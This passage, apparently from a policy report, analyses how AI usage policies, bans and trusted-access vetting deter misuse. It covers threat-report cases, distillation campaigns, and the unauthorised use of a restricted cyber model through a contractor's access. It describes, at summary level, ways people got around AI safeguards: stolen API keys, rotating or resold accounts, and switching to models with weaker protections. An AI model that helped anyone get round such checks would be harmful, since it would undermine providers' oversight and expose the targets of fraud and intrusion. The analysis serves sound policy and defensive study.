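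Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has many of the same rules and also bans sexually explicit content, among other things. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*. Some of its rules draw distinctions that users are unlikely to guess. If an AI system recommends the outcome of an insurance claim, a qualified person must normally review the recommendation, and the claimant must be told that AI was involved. Where the law allows, the insurer can skip the review if it pays the claim in full, but not if it pays a reduced amount. A claims handler who sends out AI-recommended refusals without reading them could therefore be breaking Anthropic's rules as well as the insurer's.

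Users accept these rules by using the service. Anthropic's policy applies to anyone who submits text to its AI model, Claude, including people who reach Claude through another company's app and may not know the policy exists. Others click past it when they open an account, as most people did with NameDrop's terms.

### Finding and punishing a breach

OpenAI once checked many uses in advance. Until October 2022, developers had to wait for approval of their applications, and until that November they had to register them, according to the change log in the company's policy. OpenAI then switched to automated and manual monitoring, so people could start immediately, but it would discover most misuse only after the misuse had begun.

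Anthropic also relies on monitoring. If it suspects a breach, it may warn the user, slow or limit their use, or suspend or close their account. Separate filters can block an answer as Claude produces it, but Anthropic does not treat a blocked answer as proof that the user broke the policy. Both companies let users appeal.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026). It banned more than sixteen times as many accounts as in the first half of 2025, when it banned 690,000 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025).

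Misuse probably did not rise sixteenfold. Anthropic may have gained users or improved its detection, and many of the accounts were probably fakes that resellers had opened in bulk. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* gives three grounds for a ban: repeated breaches of the usage policy, other breaches of the terms of service, and opening an account from a country that Anthropic does not serve. The total does not separate these, so it includes people who wanted ordinary help with homework but lived in an unsupported country.

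Appeals give a rough idea of how often Anthropic bans the wrong people. About 11% of appeals succeeded in the first half of 2026, up from about 3% in the previous six months, when the company overturned 1,700 bans after 52,000 appeals, according to *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*. Anthropic may have made more mistakes or reviewed appeals more generously. Only about 3.5% of bans led to an appeal, which fits with most of the accounts being disposable, although some users with a good case may not have bothered.

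### Fraud, intrusion and propaganda

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The company chose them because they were notable or new, and says they are not typical of misuse.

In one fraud, a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps told customers that the people on them were real, but about three-quarters of the profiles were characters played by Claude. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people, who had to pay to keep talking. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, so no single conversation revealed the scheme. Most of the studio's accounts came through resellers, and Anthropic says it often catches such accounts through general checks for account abuse, which don't depend on what anyone typed.

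OpenAI needed a lead from WhatsApp to find a group of ChatGPT accounts used by a scam network in Cambodia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that people were using the accounts for fake romances, bogus investments and impersonation of the police. OpenAI banned the accounts. Some of the users' conversations mentioned debts, detention and escape attempts, which suggests that the network was forcing some of its workers to run the scams. A usage policy won't deter someone in that position, because losing a ChatGPT account matters far less than what their captors can do to them.

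The intrusions were more serious. Anthropic identified a group that had used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and links it to Russian state espionage. Other intruders, whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion group, stole a victim's API key, a code that lets a program use an AI model and bills the key's owner. They used it for about three weeks to attack further targets. People who use a stolen key bypass the sign-up page, so they are never asked to accept the usage policy.

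Influence campaigns usually left more traces. One person in rural Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 300 fake news stories supporting a political party. The operator had written that "no one knows the news is fake", so the problem was not ignorance of the rule against disinformation. Anthropic found the accounts through its own investigations.

Operators in Russia, which OpenAI does not serve, hid their location and used ChatGPT to promote a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) traces the investigation from AI-generated social media posts to the institute's website, where 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI checked were copies of work published elsewhere. The posts attracted few views. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*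 (2026) reports that another Russian campaign used a fake research organisation in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for.

### How much a ban costs the user

A ban costs someone with a supply of fake accounts the price of the next account. If that is $20, the expected penalty is at most $20 per account, even if the company catches every breach. A subscriber who has built years of work around one account has much more to lose. Bans are therefore most likely to deter established customers, most of whom were not planning fraud.

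Anthropic's records include several users who kept using Claude after being banned. In May 2026 it banned the accounts behind a service that gave covert access to Claude to researchers in unsupported countries, some of whom were working on dangerous viruses. The operator regained access within days and was using consumer subscriptions under new identities within weeks.

A ban can come too late to stop misuse. A consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic closed the account, but the finished system ran on the agency's own computers without Claude.

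Anthropic can make a ban harder to evade by requiring suspicious users to prove their identity. This is a technical control, but it also makes the policy's threat of a ban more credible.

### Distillation in breach of the terms

In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong AI model, saves the answers and trains a weaker model to imitate them. The technique is legal in itself, and companies regularly use it to make smaller versions of their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic object when others distill their models to build competitors.

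OpenAI's policy forbids using its models or their outputs to prepare training material for models intended as substitutes for its own. Since November 2026, the policy has explicitly included scoring answers and filtering data, even if another party trains the resulting model. It exempts uses that a customer's contract allows. Anthropic's policy forbids using outputs to train an AI model without the company's permission.

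On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of breaking such limits on a vast scale. Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and dated the practice back to at least 2024. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as describing these campaigns as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' AI development strategy.

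Anthropic, which had measured some of this traffic, attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. It says Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts in one group alone, and quickly moved its traffic to a second group when Anthropic banned the first. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, but the US agencies also named five of them.

Reuters reported a Chinese response in November, in an article AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). US officials had raised the matter at talks in Chengdu in July, two months before the public accusation. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. This account comes from a US official, and China's internet regulator did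 not respond to Reuters.

The same US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. But two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms and data.

Some of the work was public. Reuters found a November 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described using about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model to help train one of Alibaba's. Fear of a penalty did not stop them from publishing, though they may have considered academic research exempt from OpenAI's terms or not thought about the terms at all.

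One episode allows a rough comparison between a usage policy and technical safeguards. Anthropic says Z.AI tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model, gave up because the model's safeguards were spoiling the results, and switched to an older Claude model and a rival company's model with weaker protection. Anthropic's policy covered both of its own models equally, so it cannot explain the switch. The safeguards protected Fable but diverted the effort to other models.

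Contracts are also weak here because they bind only the people who agree to them. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese company, trained on conversations with Claude that it had bought from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through intermediaries. A company that only buys such records doesn't have to open an account or accept any terms.

### What ban counts and threat reports can show

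These records show that people break the policies, that the companies catch some of them, and that a few do serious damage, but they cannot show how many people the policies deter.

A company could publish the same number of bans whether its usage policy prevented a third of all misuse or none. Suppose 3 million people would misuse a chatbot in a year without a policy. If the policy deters 1 million of them and the company catches half of the rest, it bans 1 million people. It also bans 1 million if the policy deters nobody and the company catches a third. Telling these cases apart would require either a good estimate of the detection rate or a comparable group of users with no policy, and the companies have published neither.

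Counting accounts is also a poor way to count people. The propagandist in Bangladesh would count 29 times, while a company with hundreds of users behind one reseller's account might count once. Narrower figures are incomplete. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but included only cases with enough detail for a thorough assessment.

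Threat reports are an even more biased sample, because everyone in them ignored the policy. A would-be fraudster who read the rules, worried about getting caught and gave up would not appear in them, and neither would a student who decided not to have an essay written. A dozen cases of determined spies and fraudsters therefore don't show that the rules have no effect on anyone.

There is weak evidence that honest users pay attention to usage policies. When Anthropic relaxed its rules on political content in 2025, it said that users had found the old ones too broad and complained that they limited legitimate research and writing, according to Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks*. Some of those users may have been following the written rules, but others may have noticed them only when Claude refused a request.

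An AI company could test whether reminding users of a rule reduces misuse. It could show a randomly chosen half of new users a reminder, such as that Anthropic forbids fake reviews, and compare how often its software detected breaches of that rule in each half. If the software normally caught 1% of users breaking the rule, the company would need roughly 150,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 0.9%. Few employers could run such a test, but a company that bans millions of accounts in six months could. The test would measure the effect of the reminder, not the full policy, and would miss anyone who responded by hiding their misuse better.

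### The case for a policy that deters nobody

Even if a usage policy never changed a single user's mind, a company would still have reasons to write one.

A usage policy gives the company clear grounds for a ban, which is especially useful when the content alone doesn't show whether one is justified. Anthropic describes researchers who used Claude to design or modify toxins, in projects with largely medical aims. It had designed its filters to let most of this work through, because the same research can produce painkillers or poisons, and nobody could reliably tell the researchers' intentions from their questions. But the researchers had broken the rule on unsupported regions, so Anthropic closed their accounts.

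A company could probably refuse service without a detailed rulebook. OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access whenever it reasonably believes that is necessary to protect people or its service. But written rules make bans more predictable and give appeals a standard to be judged against, much as ICML's written ban made its penalties easier to defend.

The terms can also support a lawsuit. Microsoft sued ten members of a foreign group called Storm-2139 in January 2025, accusing them of bypassing the protections on its AI service, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025). Laws against computer intrusion may cover such conduct even without a usage policy. The terms matter more for distillation because it is legal in itself, so a company may have little to rely on except the contract. Winning damages would be difficult if the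 developer were in another country and used a chain of resellers.

Honest users can learn rules from the policy that they could not work out for themselves. An insurer cannot be expected to guess that different rules apply to paying a claim and reducing one, and a software company may need to know that OpenAI allows it to test a model but not to use the scores to train a rival. Informing these users is the only function of the policy that changes behaviour. It prevents careless misuse, but only if people read the relevant sentence. Following the policy can also leave flaws undiscovered. OpenAI forbids "unsolicited safety testing", so a conscientious researcher may miss a flaw that an attacker will look for.

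Finally, usage policies define what monitoring software should look for. "Irresponsible use" is too vague to search for, but software can look for signs of weapons design or large-scale copying once a company has forbidden them. Enforcement also influences the policies. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) lists enforcement priorities among the reasons for rewriting the rules, and after finding people using Claude to develop weapons, the company introduced new software to detect such requests. The policies also identify which restrictions a company may lift for approved customers, as OpenAI does for some national security work and both companies do for vetted cybersecurity specialists.

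The AI company's policy gives the insurer another reason to supervise its own staff. An AI company can cut off a whole organisation as well as a single user, so one handler's misuse could leave the other 499 without the system. That threat is more likely to deter the insurer than a person with 29 accounts, because the insurer is easy to identify and has a lot of work to lose.

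## Restricted access to cyber models: OpenAI's vetting programme and the Claude Mythos Preview incident

AI companies know almost nothing about most of the people who accept their usage policies, but they restrict a few capabilities to people who apply, verify their identity and agree to extra terms. Companies running these trusted access programmes, like the insurer deciding about its unfiltered system, have to judge how far to rely on a user's word.

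### Why a security tester gets answers that others do not

Suppose a hospital hires a security tester to check whether an intruder could break into its appointment system. The tester asks an AI model to find a flaw in the software and write a program that exploits it, to prove that the flaw is real and worth fixing. A criminal planning to break into the same hospital would ask for the same thing. Only the tester has the hospital's permission, but the model cannot verify this from the text of the request.

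If a hospital and a criminal both ask a model to find security flaws, a model that refuses both leaves the hospital with an undiscovered flaw, while one that answers both helps the criminal. Vetting lets the developer avoid this choice by considering who is asking as well as what they ask for.

OpenAI launched its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added more tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The company now calls it Daybreak. According to OpenAI's overview, ordinary accounts can get help reviewing code and fixing flaws. Blue tier members get fewer refusals from several models for defensive work such as analysing malware. The Red tier, open only to organisations, covers writing exploits and penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission). It also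 includes models specialised for cyber work.

Defenders can gain a lot from early access. Anthropic gave selected organisations a model called Claude Mythos Preview before any wider release. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox. Attackers with a similar model would have found some of those flaws too. But every person a developer approves may misuse the model or give somebody else access.

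### The terms of Trusted Access for Cyber

Organisations that apply to OpenAI's vetting programme accept an addendum to their ordinary contract. Individuals apply through a separate process. The description below is based on the addendum as of August 2026.

The organisation first fills in an intake form with its identity, its main contact and how it plans to use the models. OpenAI can ask for more information before and after it grants access. Approval is not automatic, and signing a larger contract does not guarantee it.

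The organisation then guarantees that everything on the form is true "in all respects" and agrees to tell OpenAI about any material change. Giving false information or failing to update the form is a material breach of the contract. The employee who submits the form states only that the answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge after reasonable enquiry. The organisation is therefore responsible even for an honest mistake, which gives it a reason to check the form carefully, but the guarantee does not help OpenAI recognise a lie.

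The organisation may use the programme only for legitimate, defensive and authorised security work by its own staff. A separate clause forbids "cyber abuse", including unauthorised access, credential theft, destructive software and denial-of-service attacks. It allows staff to analyse malware and plan authorised attacks, provided they don't target a live system without permission.

These rules name particular acts, as the better honesty oaths did. A tester who breaks into a former client's network would find it hard to believe this was authorised. But the organisation accepts the rules, and an employee who is later tempted to break them may never have seen them.

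Under the credentials clause, the customer may give access only to staff who need it, may not share or sell it without OpenAI's written consent, and is responsible for everything anyone does with its approved accounts and keys. The customer must also tell OpenAI immediately if it learns of or reasonably suspects unauthorised access or unapproved use.

The duty to report could give OpenAI information that its own monitoring would miss, such as when a manager later discovers that a tester lacked permission for a job. However, a customer that reports a breach risks losing its access, and one that does not monitor its staff will have little to report. For this clause to work well, OpenAI would have to treat honest reports leniently, and the terms do not commit it to doing so.

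OpenAI reserves the right to take any action it considers necessary to protect its services or business. It can suspend or end access without a refund, demand more documents, add conditions or go to court. Under this clause, OpenAI does not have to prove a breach first, so it can act quickly.

The last clause carries the heaviest penalty. It is an indemnity, which requires the customer to cover whatever OpenAI owes a third party because somebody used the approved credentials in breach of the terms. The limits on liability in the ordinary contract do not apply. Suppose those limits would have capped a security firm's liability at $200,000, and one of its employees uses the firm's access to break into a hospital. If the hospital sues OpenAI and wins $5 million, the firm would owe OpenAI the full $5 million plus legal fees. Government bodies that cannot lawfully agree to such a clause are exempt.

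An established security firm has good reason to fear a bill from OpenAI and to supervise its testers. The clause is much less of a deterrent to the tester who commits the breach, because he or she may lose a job but will not be billed by OpenAI. It is almost no deterrent to a company with no assets that criminals have set up to get through the vetting.

### Identity checks and hardware keys

The person who submits an organisation's form must show OpenAI a government ID and give basic information about the business. The owner of the organisation's workspace then chooses which employees get access, so the programme depends partly on employers knowing their own staff.

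Persona, an identity verification company, checks the IDs of individual members. OpenAI also looks at other signals, such as whether the applicant's device seems secure, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. These checks link an account to a real person, so anyone OpenAI expels for misuse cannot return as easily as the propagandist in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts.

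OpenAI has also made members' accounts harder to steal. From 1 June 2026, it required individuals who used its most capable and permissive cyber models to turn on Advanced Account Security, which replaces passwords with passkeys. These are login credentials stored on a phone, computer or physical key. In July the company announced that from 1 September individual members would need a passkey on a physical security key, because a thief cannot easily copy one. Its later guidance gave existing members until 1 October. Anyone who does not comply keeps an ordinary ChatGPT account but loses the extra capabilities.

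Ho and colleagues recommended the same kind of key to hospitals that could not rely on phishing training. With passwords, text-message codes and ordinary email recovery switched off, a member who falls for a fake login page has no password to give away. But the key cannot stop a member from logging in and asking questions on someone else's behalf.

Instead of following the June rule, organisations could attest that their own login system resisted phishing, so OpenAI accepted a promise from a company where it imposed a technical requirement on an individual. OpenAI is stricter about its newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber. An organisation needs separate approval and a check of its security set-up before its staff can use it.

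The table sorts the parts of the programme into promises, checks and penalties, and gives a likely way for each to fail.

| Element | Type | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Intake form and review | Check | The applicant gives false but plausible answers |
| Guarantee that the answers are true | Promise | The applicant is prepared to lie |
| Approved uses and ban on cyber abuse | Promise | An employee never sees the rules, or ignores them |
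| Ban on sharing access | Promise | An employee does a friend a favour |
| Duty to report misuse | Promise | The organisation does not look, or prefers not to tell |
| Government ID check | Check | A real person with a real ID has bad intentions |
| Hardware key | Check | The owner of the key cooperates with an outsider |
| Suspension | Penalty | OpenAI does not find out |
| Indemnity | Penalty | The organisation cannot pay, or the culprit will not have to |

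The checks mostly happen before a member uses the model, or at login. They can keep out a fraudster who would sign any promise but cannot produce a convincing identity and employer. Once they have access, members are constrained by the promises, the penalties and any remaining technical safeguards, some of which OpenAI keeps even for the Red tier.

### No course and no published rate

OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* describes the identity and use-case requirements as "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". OpenAI argues that, combined with its other cyber safeguards, the requirements reduce the risk meaningfully, which lets it offer more powerful tools to more defenders. The claim is modest and probably true, but OpenAI does not quantify it.

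Neither the addendum nor the programme's overview mentions a training course or an exam, or gives a misuse rate for approved users. The programme's help articles, listed in OpenAI's *Daybreak*, are guides to setting up access, moving accounts and fixing technical problems. Applicants may have to describe their security experience, and many will have had professional training elsewhere. OpenAI relies on that experience and does not teach members its own rules.

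A published rate would be useful, but it would not show how much the promises reduce misuse, and neither does a count of banned accounts. A low rate could also result from the identity checks or the kind of people who apply.

The programme offers a convenient way to test whether a promise reduces misuse. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the Daybreak setting is off by default, and members switch it on when they want fewer refusals. OpenAI could ask a randomly chosen half of them to confirm one sentence at that moment, such as "I have written permission to test this system", and then compare how often each half asked for help with systems they had no permission to test. The promise would be specific and would come just before the act, when oaths in the tax game worked best.

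### The Claude Mythos Preview incident

In April 2026, people without Anthropic's approval used Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's most restricted models. Anthropic had withheld the model from general release because it could attack computers. In tests, it had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

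- 7 April: Anthropic announced the model and Project Glasswing, its scheme for sharing it. The Next Web counts 12 launch partners, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and about 40 other organisations. They were to use the model for defensive security work.
- The same day: a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to it, according to an unnamed source.
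- 21 April: Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) made the access public. Anthropic responded that it was investigating.
- 28 April: a bulletin from a Californian state agency, CAL-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), relayed Anthropic's report that it had revoked the access.

According to these dates, outsiders used the model for two weeks before the public heard of it. CAL-CSIC dates the release to 14 April, which would shorten that period to one week.

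Anthropic's statements support only part of the story. It told Bloomberg that it was looking into a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", meaning an outside supplier's systems. It added that it had found no sign of the activity reaching its own systems or spreading beyond that supplier. Anthropic did not admit at that point that anyone had got in, but the later report that it had revoked the access implies that somebody had. Anthropic also told the Californian agency that it had no other concerns about access control.

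Everything else comes from people close to the group or from documents they supplied. Bloomberg relied on one person, who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal, and on documentation its journalists saw. The group also provided screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model that day, but not of what its members had done with it before.

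According to SiliconANGLE (2026), one member of the forum reportedly worked for a contractor that evaluates AI models for Anthropic, and the group used that person's access. The Next Web is more cautious, saying that the contractor's employee apparently helped, at least in part. CAL-CSIC puts the number of outsiders at three, based on public reports.

The source told Bloomberg that the group used Mythos regularly but not for cybersecurity. The forum exists to gather information about unreleased AI models, and its members reportedly described their motive as curiosity. The AI Track's *Anthropic Investigates Unauthorized Access to Claude Mythos Preview*, a second-hand summary, adds that they avoided hacking partly to escape notice. It also repeats a claim that the group could use other unreleased models, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's assurance that it had no other concerns.

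If the account of their caution is right, the group behaved like the intruders who shortened their visits to decoy computers after seeing a warning banner. They limited what they did to reduce the risk of discovery but kept using the model. The claim that they attacked nobody deserves some scepticism, because they would be unlikely to tell a journalist if they had.

Anthropic's report on misuse from December 2025 to August 2026 slightly supports the claim. Apart from one case of distillation, none of the operations it describes involved Mythos or the related Fable models. But the report covers only selected cases, so a small incident could be missing for other reasons.

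### Who had promised what

The approved partners and the people in the forum were in very different positions. A contractor that evaluates a company's unreleased models would normally promise not to share its access, and its employees would normally promise the contractor the same. The press reports do not describe either contract. If the employee had made such a promise and deliberately gave the people in the forum access, this was knowing misuse, and the promise did not prevent it.

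The other members of the forum had probably not accepted the extra duties that come with restricted access to Mythos, though Anthropic's general usage policy still covered them and laws against unauthorised access to computers may also apply. A contract can make a supplier liable for what such outsiders do with the supplier's access, as OpenAI's addendum does.

A duty to report might not have revealed the incident sooner. The employee would have had to report their own breach, and the contractor's managers may have known nothing about it. The public learned of it because somebody talked to a journalist. Anthropic may have learned of it the same way, since it said it was investigating "a report", but it could already have had suspicions.

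A single case is not enough to estimate a failure rate, particularly when it became news because it was a failure. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes David Lindner, head of information security at the software company Contrast Security, who thought thousands of people probably had access through the approved companies and that a leak was bound to happen. Lindner also concluded that China must already have obtained the model, but the incident is not evidence of that.

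A calculation supports Lindner's first point. Suppose 2,000 people have access and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in during the first month. Almost everyone would keep the promise, and compliance in a survey would be very high. But if they act independently, the chance that at least one of them breaks it is 1 − 0.999^2,000, or about 86%. A promise that 99.9% of people keep is therefore poor protection when one person can let an outsider in.

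The Next Web argues that the incident undermined Anthropic's restricted release without entirely defeating it. This seems right, because the approved companies still had time to look for flaws before the model became more widely available, and access by three curious people was much less dangerous than a general release would have been. But Anthropic's vetting was not the reason for the outsiders' restraint, if they showed any. A criminal group with the same access would have had up to two weeks to use it.

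### Anthropic's later vetting

Anthropic now approves security workers through its Cyber Verification Program, which it divided into three tiers in October 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes them:

- Defense Access is for security operations, the analysis of malware and similar work. Individuals can apply as well as organisations, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
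- Red Team Access is for authorised attacks and the development of exploits. Only organisations can apply, and each may have up to 75 approved users.
- Specialized Access is for tests of critical systems such as power grids and transfers between banks. The limit is 25 users per organisation, and Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government.

Every applicant goes through an identity or business check, but most of the security requirements begin as attestations. An organisation that wants Red Team Access attests that it has phishing-resistant login systems, company accounts and devices, controls on outgoing network traffic, and background checks. Several of these would make it harder for an employee to share access with friends in an online forum, if the organisation really has them.

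Anthropic's software enforces some of these promises. Customers who manage access through its developer console cannot activate a workspace until the workspace's API key settings meet the tier's requirements. If an organisation exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. The software cannot verify that an organisation has carried out background checks, so Anthropic has to take the organisation's word or ask for evidence.

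The limits on user numbers make it less likely that someone in an organisation will let an outsider in. If each user again has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 7% in a group of 75 and 2.5% in a group of 25. The total risk across a hundred such organisations would still be high, but each has few enough users for a manager to know them all.

Applicants for Red Team Access must also prove that they do this kind of work. An established testing firm can cite a recognised accreditation or its record of reporting flaws. An in-house team can offer professional certificates in offensive security, published research or a redacted test report. A small testing firm without an accreditation must have at least two certified testers and provide other evidence.

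The certificates are the closest thing to required training in either company's cyber programme. They show that a tester has the skills for the job and has worked to enter the profession, so they should help to screen out impostors. They are weak evidence of honesty, and a skilled tester who turns to crime is more dangerous than an unskilled one. Anthropic's description of the application process does not mention a course on its own rules.

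Anthropic also relies on monitoring after approval. It normally requires members to let it store their conversations so that it can look for misuse, although some customers are exempt. An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* adds that people must normally be able to review the automated warnings. That version also lists reasons an organisation might not get access, including the risk that somebody could compel it to hand the access over and a customer base that is mainly military, intelligence or law enforcement. An honest applicant could still have to break a promise if its government ordered it to, so Anthropic considers the applicant's circumstances as well as its intentions.

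### Access for biology research

OpenAI has a similar programme for biology, where the same knowledge can help develop a vaccine or a weapon. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* contains the same guarantee of true answers, a comparable list of approved uses, a right to suspend access and an indemnity. Its indemnity clause, unlike the cyber addendum's, does not lift the ordinary contract's limits on the customer's liability.

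The form puts more emphasis on how the applicant supervises its own staff. It covers misconduct policies, reporting channels, and controls against insiders, such as regular access reviews and, where appropriate, background checks. It also covers a named person responsible for watching for insider threats and overseeing use of the programme. The organisation agrees to tell OpenAI within 24 hours about any suspected misuse or unauthorised access.

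OpenAI asks organisations to attest to these arrangements. They are still more useful than a promise not to misuse the model, because an arrangement such as a named overseer can catch a scientist who never intended to keep a promise. Such an arrangement is also easier to verify. OpenAI could phone the overseer and ask when they last reviewed the list of users, but it cannot verify in advance that nobody will misuse the model.

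Vetting can also replace some monitoring. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, a more specialised family of biology models, in two tiers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, the Discovery tier, for everyday scientific work, has stricter monitoring than the Research tier, which offers newer models for frontier work and requires additional review. Lighter monitoring may avoid interrupting legitimate research on dangerous subjects, but OpenAI then relies more on its judgement of applicants in the tier where a mistaken approval could do more damage.

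## Comparing the cases and estimating the effect on an access decision

The table compares the main cases that included a group without the measure or with a weaker version of it. Percentages in brackets are relative changes.

| Study | Measure and people | Misuse | Compared with | Fall in misuse | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Lesson after a phishing click, 19,789 hospital staff | Careless | Random group with no lesson | 1.7 points (12%) | Most people closed the lesson within seconds |
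| Lain and colleagues | Lesson after a phishing click, 14,733 company staff | Careless | Random group with no lesson | Rise of 0.9 points (16%) | Tested only one design of page |
| Lain and colleagues | Short warning on suspicious emails, same staff | Careless | Random group with no warning | 6.5 points (64%) | Only the fake emails carried it |
| Kowaleski and colleagues | More ethics in a licensing exam, nearly 1.2 million financial staff | Knowing, some malicious | Colleagues who passed a version with less ethics | 0.25 points if 1% offend each year (25%) | Not randomised |
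| Zickfeld and colleagues | Honesty oaths, 21,506 online workers | Knowing | Random group with no oath | About 6 points (a fifth) | A typical lie gained 17p |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Request not to use AI, 720 online workers | Knowing | Random groups with no request | About 5 points (a fifth) | Small groups |
| Kim and colleagues | Ban on AI, 1,920 conference reviewers | Knowing | Random group with limited permission | 12.8 points (20%) | No group without a policy |
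| Jiang and colleagues | Email after a privacy breach, 444 hospital staff | Mostly knowing | Offenders who got no email | 38 points (95%) | Counts only repeat breaches |
| Maimon and colleagues | Legal warning to intruders, 588 decoy computers | Malicious | Decoys with no warning | No fall in intrusions, but shorter visits | Many intruders may be programs |

Five of the nine results are relative reductions of between 12% and 25%. That range is a reasonable first guess for an untested measure, but the figures are similar partly by coincidence, because the studies measured different things. The oath study counted people who lied, while the ICML trial counted reviews containing AI text and compared a ban with limited permission to use AI. The two measures that did far better, the warning on suspicious emails and the hospital's message to offenders, both relied on software to detect the suspicious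 email or the offence.

### Which differences go with larger effects

Any two rows of the table differ in several ways. For example, the hospital's email did better than the phishing lessons, but it also named the patient, required a reply and went to people most of whom had broken a rule on purpose. Comparisons within a single study or field are more informative because more of the circumstances stay the same.

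The evidence is strongest for the chance of detection. Decoy computers with an administrator apparently logged in had less than a quarter as many intrusions as those with nobody logged in, whereas a legal notice did not reduce the number. Tax authorities have tested similar messages on ordinary people. *Nudging for Tax Compliance* (Antinyan and Asatryan, 2025) combines many of these experiments, in which about a quarter of taxpayers complied without a message. A simple reminder raised the probability of compliance by 2.7 percentage points. Compared with a reminder, moral appeals raised it by a further 1.4 points and deterrence messages by a further 3.2.

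Deterrence messages did best, but they raised compliance only from about 25% to 31%. The hospital's email had a much larger effect, perhaps because the employees who received it knew the hospital had caught them.

The effect of the penalty's size is harder to assess. The hospital disciplined nobody during the trial, yet its email had the largest effect in the table. ICML threatened to reject reviewers' own papers, and misuse fell by a fifth. But the hospital staff could expect discipline later, and many reviewers had good reason to think ICML would not catch them, so the comparison does not show that penalties are unimportant. In the experiment by Cagala and colleagues, a threat to exclude people from future studies made no difference, but that is a mild penalty.

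Messages seem to work better when they come shortly before the choice. Oaths in the tax game had about twice as much effect when they came immediately before the income report as when they came a few minutes earlier, and a warning on a suspicious email worked far better than a lesson given after the user clicked. The ethics exam is an exception, because its effect apparently lasted for years.

The table suggests that these measures reduce knowing misuse more than careless misuse, which would be surprising because careless people don't want to break the rule. But all the careless cases involve phishing, where an attacker is trying to cause the mistake, so they are weak evidence about carelessness in general. The exam study gives a better comparison, because everyone in it took one of two versions of the same exam. MIT Sloan reports that the extra ethics content did little for advisers with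 past misconduct. It apparently did reduce theft and fraud, however, so instruction may sometimes prevent serious wrongdoing by people who have not yet started.

A clear rule is not enough to prevent misuse. Specific oaths tended to work best in the tax game, but about half of the reviews under ICML's prominently displayed ban still contained AI text. An unclear rule can also deter people from using AI. ICML gave no specific guidance on AI to its area chairs, who oversee reviewers, and 46.9% of those who answered Kim and colleagues' survey had used it in that role. Of the 82 who explained why they had not, 30.5% gave policy-related reasons, such as uncertainty about whether ICML allowed it.

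The cases differ in too many ways to show whether workload or permitted alternatives affect misuse. Reviewers blamed their workload for breaking the AI rules, but no study in the table tested this by giving some people less work. ICML's permissive policy offered a permitted alternative, and over a third of the survey respondents under it still admitted a forbidden use, but we don't know what they would have done without that permission. An alternative also has to be good enough for people to use. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which workers preferred a commercial AI tool to the internal tools their employer had approved.

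### An estimate for 1,000 approved users

Suppose an organisation gives 1,000 approved users a lightly restricted AI system, along with a course and an acceptable-use policy. The expected harm in a year is

H = Σ n × (1 − r) × w

where n is the number of breaches of each kind without the course and policy, r is the share of them that these safeguards prevent, and w is the average harm from one breach. The symbol Σ means adding up the results for careless, knowing and malicious misuse.

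| Misuse | Breaches before (n) | Reduction (r) | Breaches after | Harm per breach (w) | Harm before | Harm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 100 | 12% | 88 | 1 | 100 | 88 |
| Knowing | 50 | 20% | 40 | 2 | 100 | 80 |
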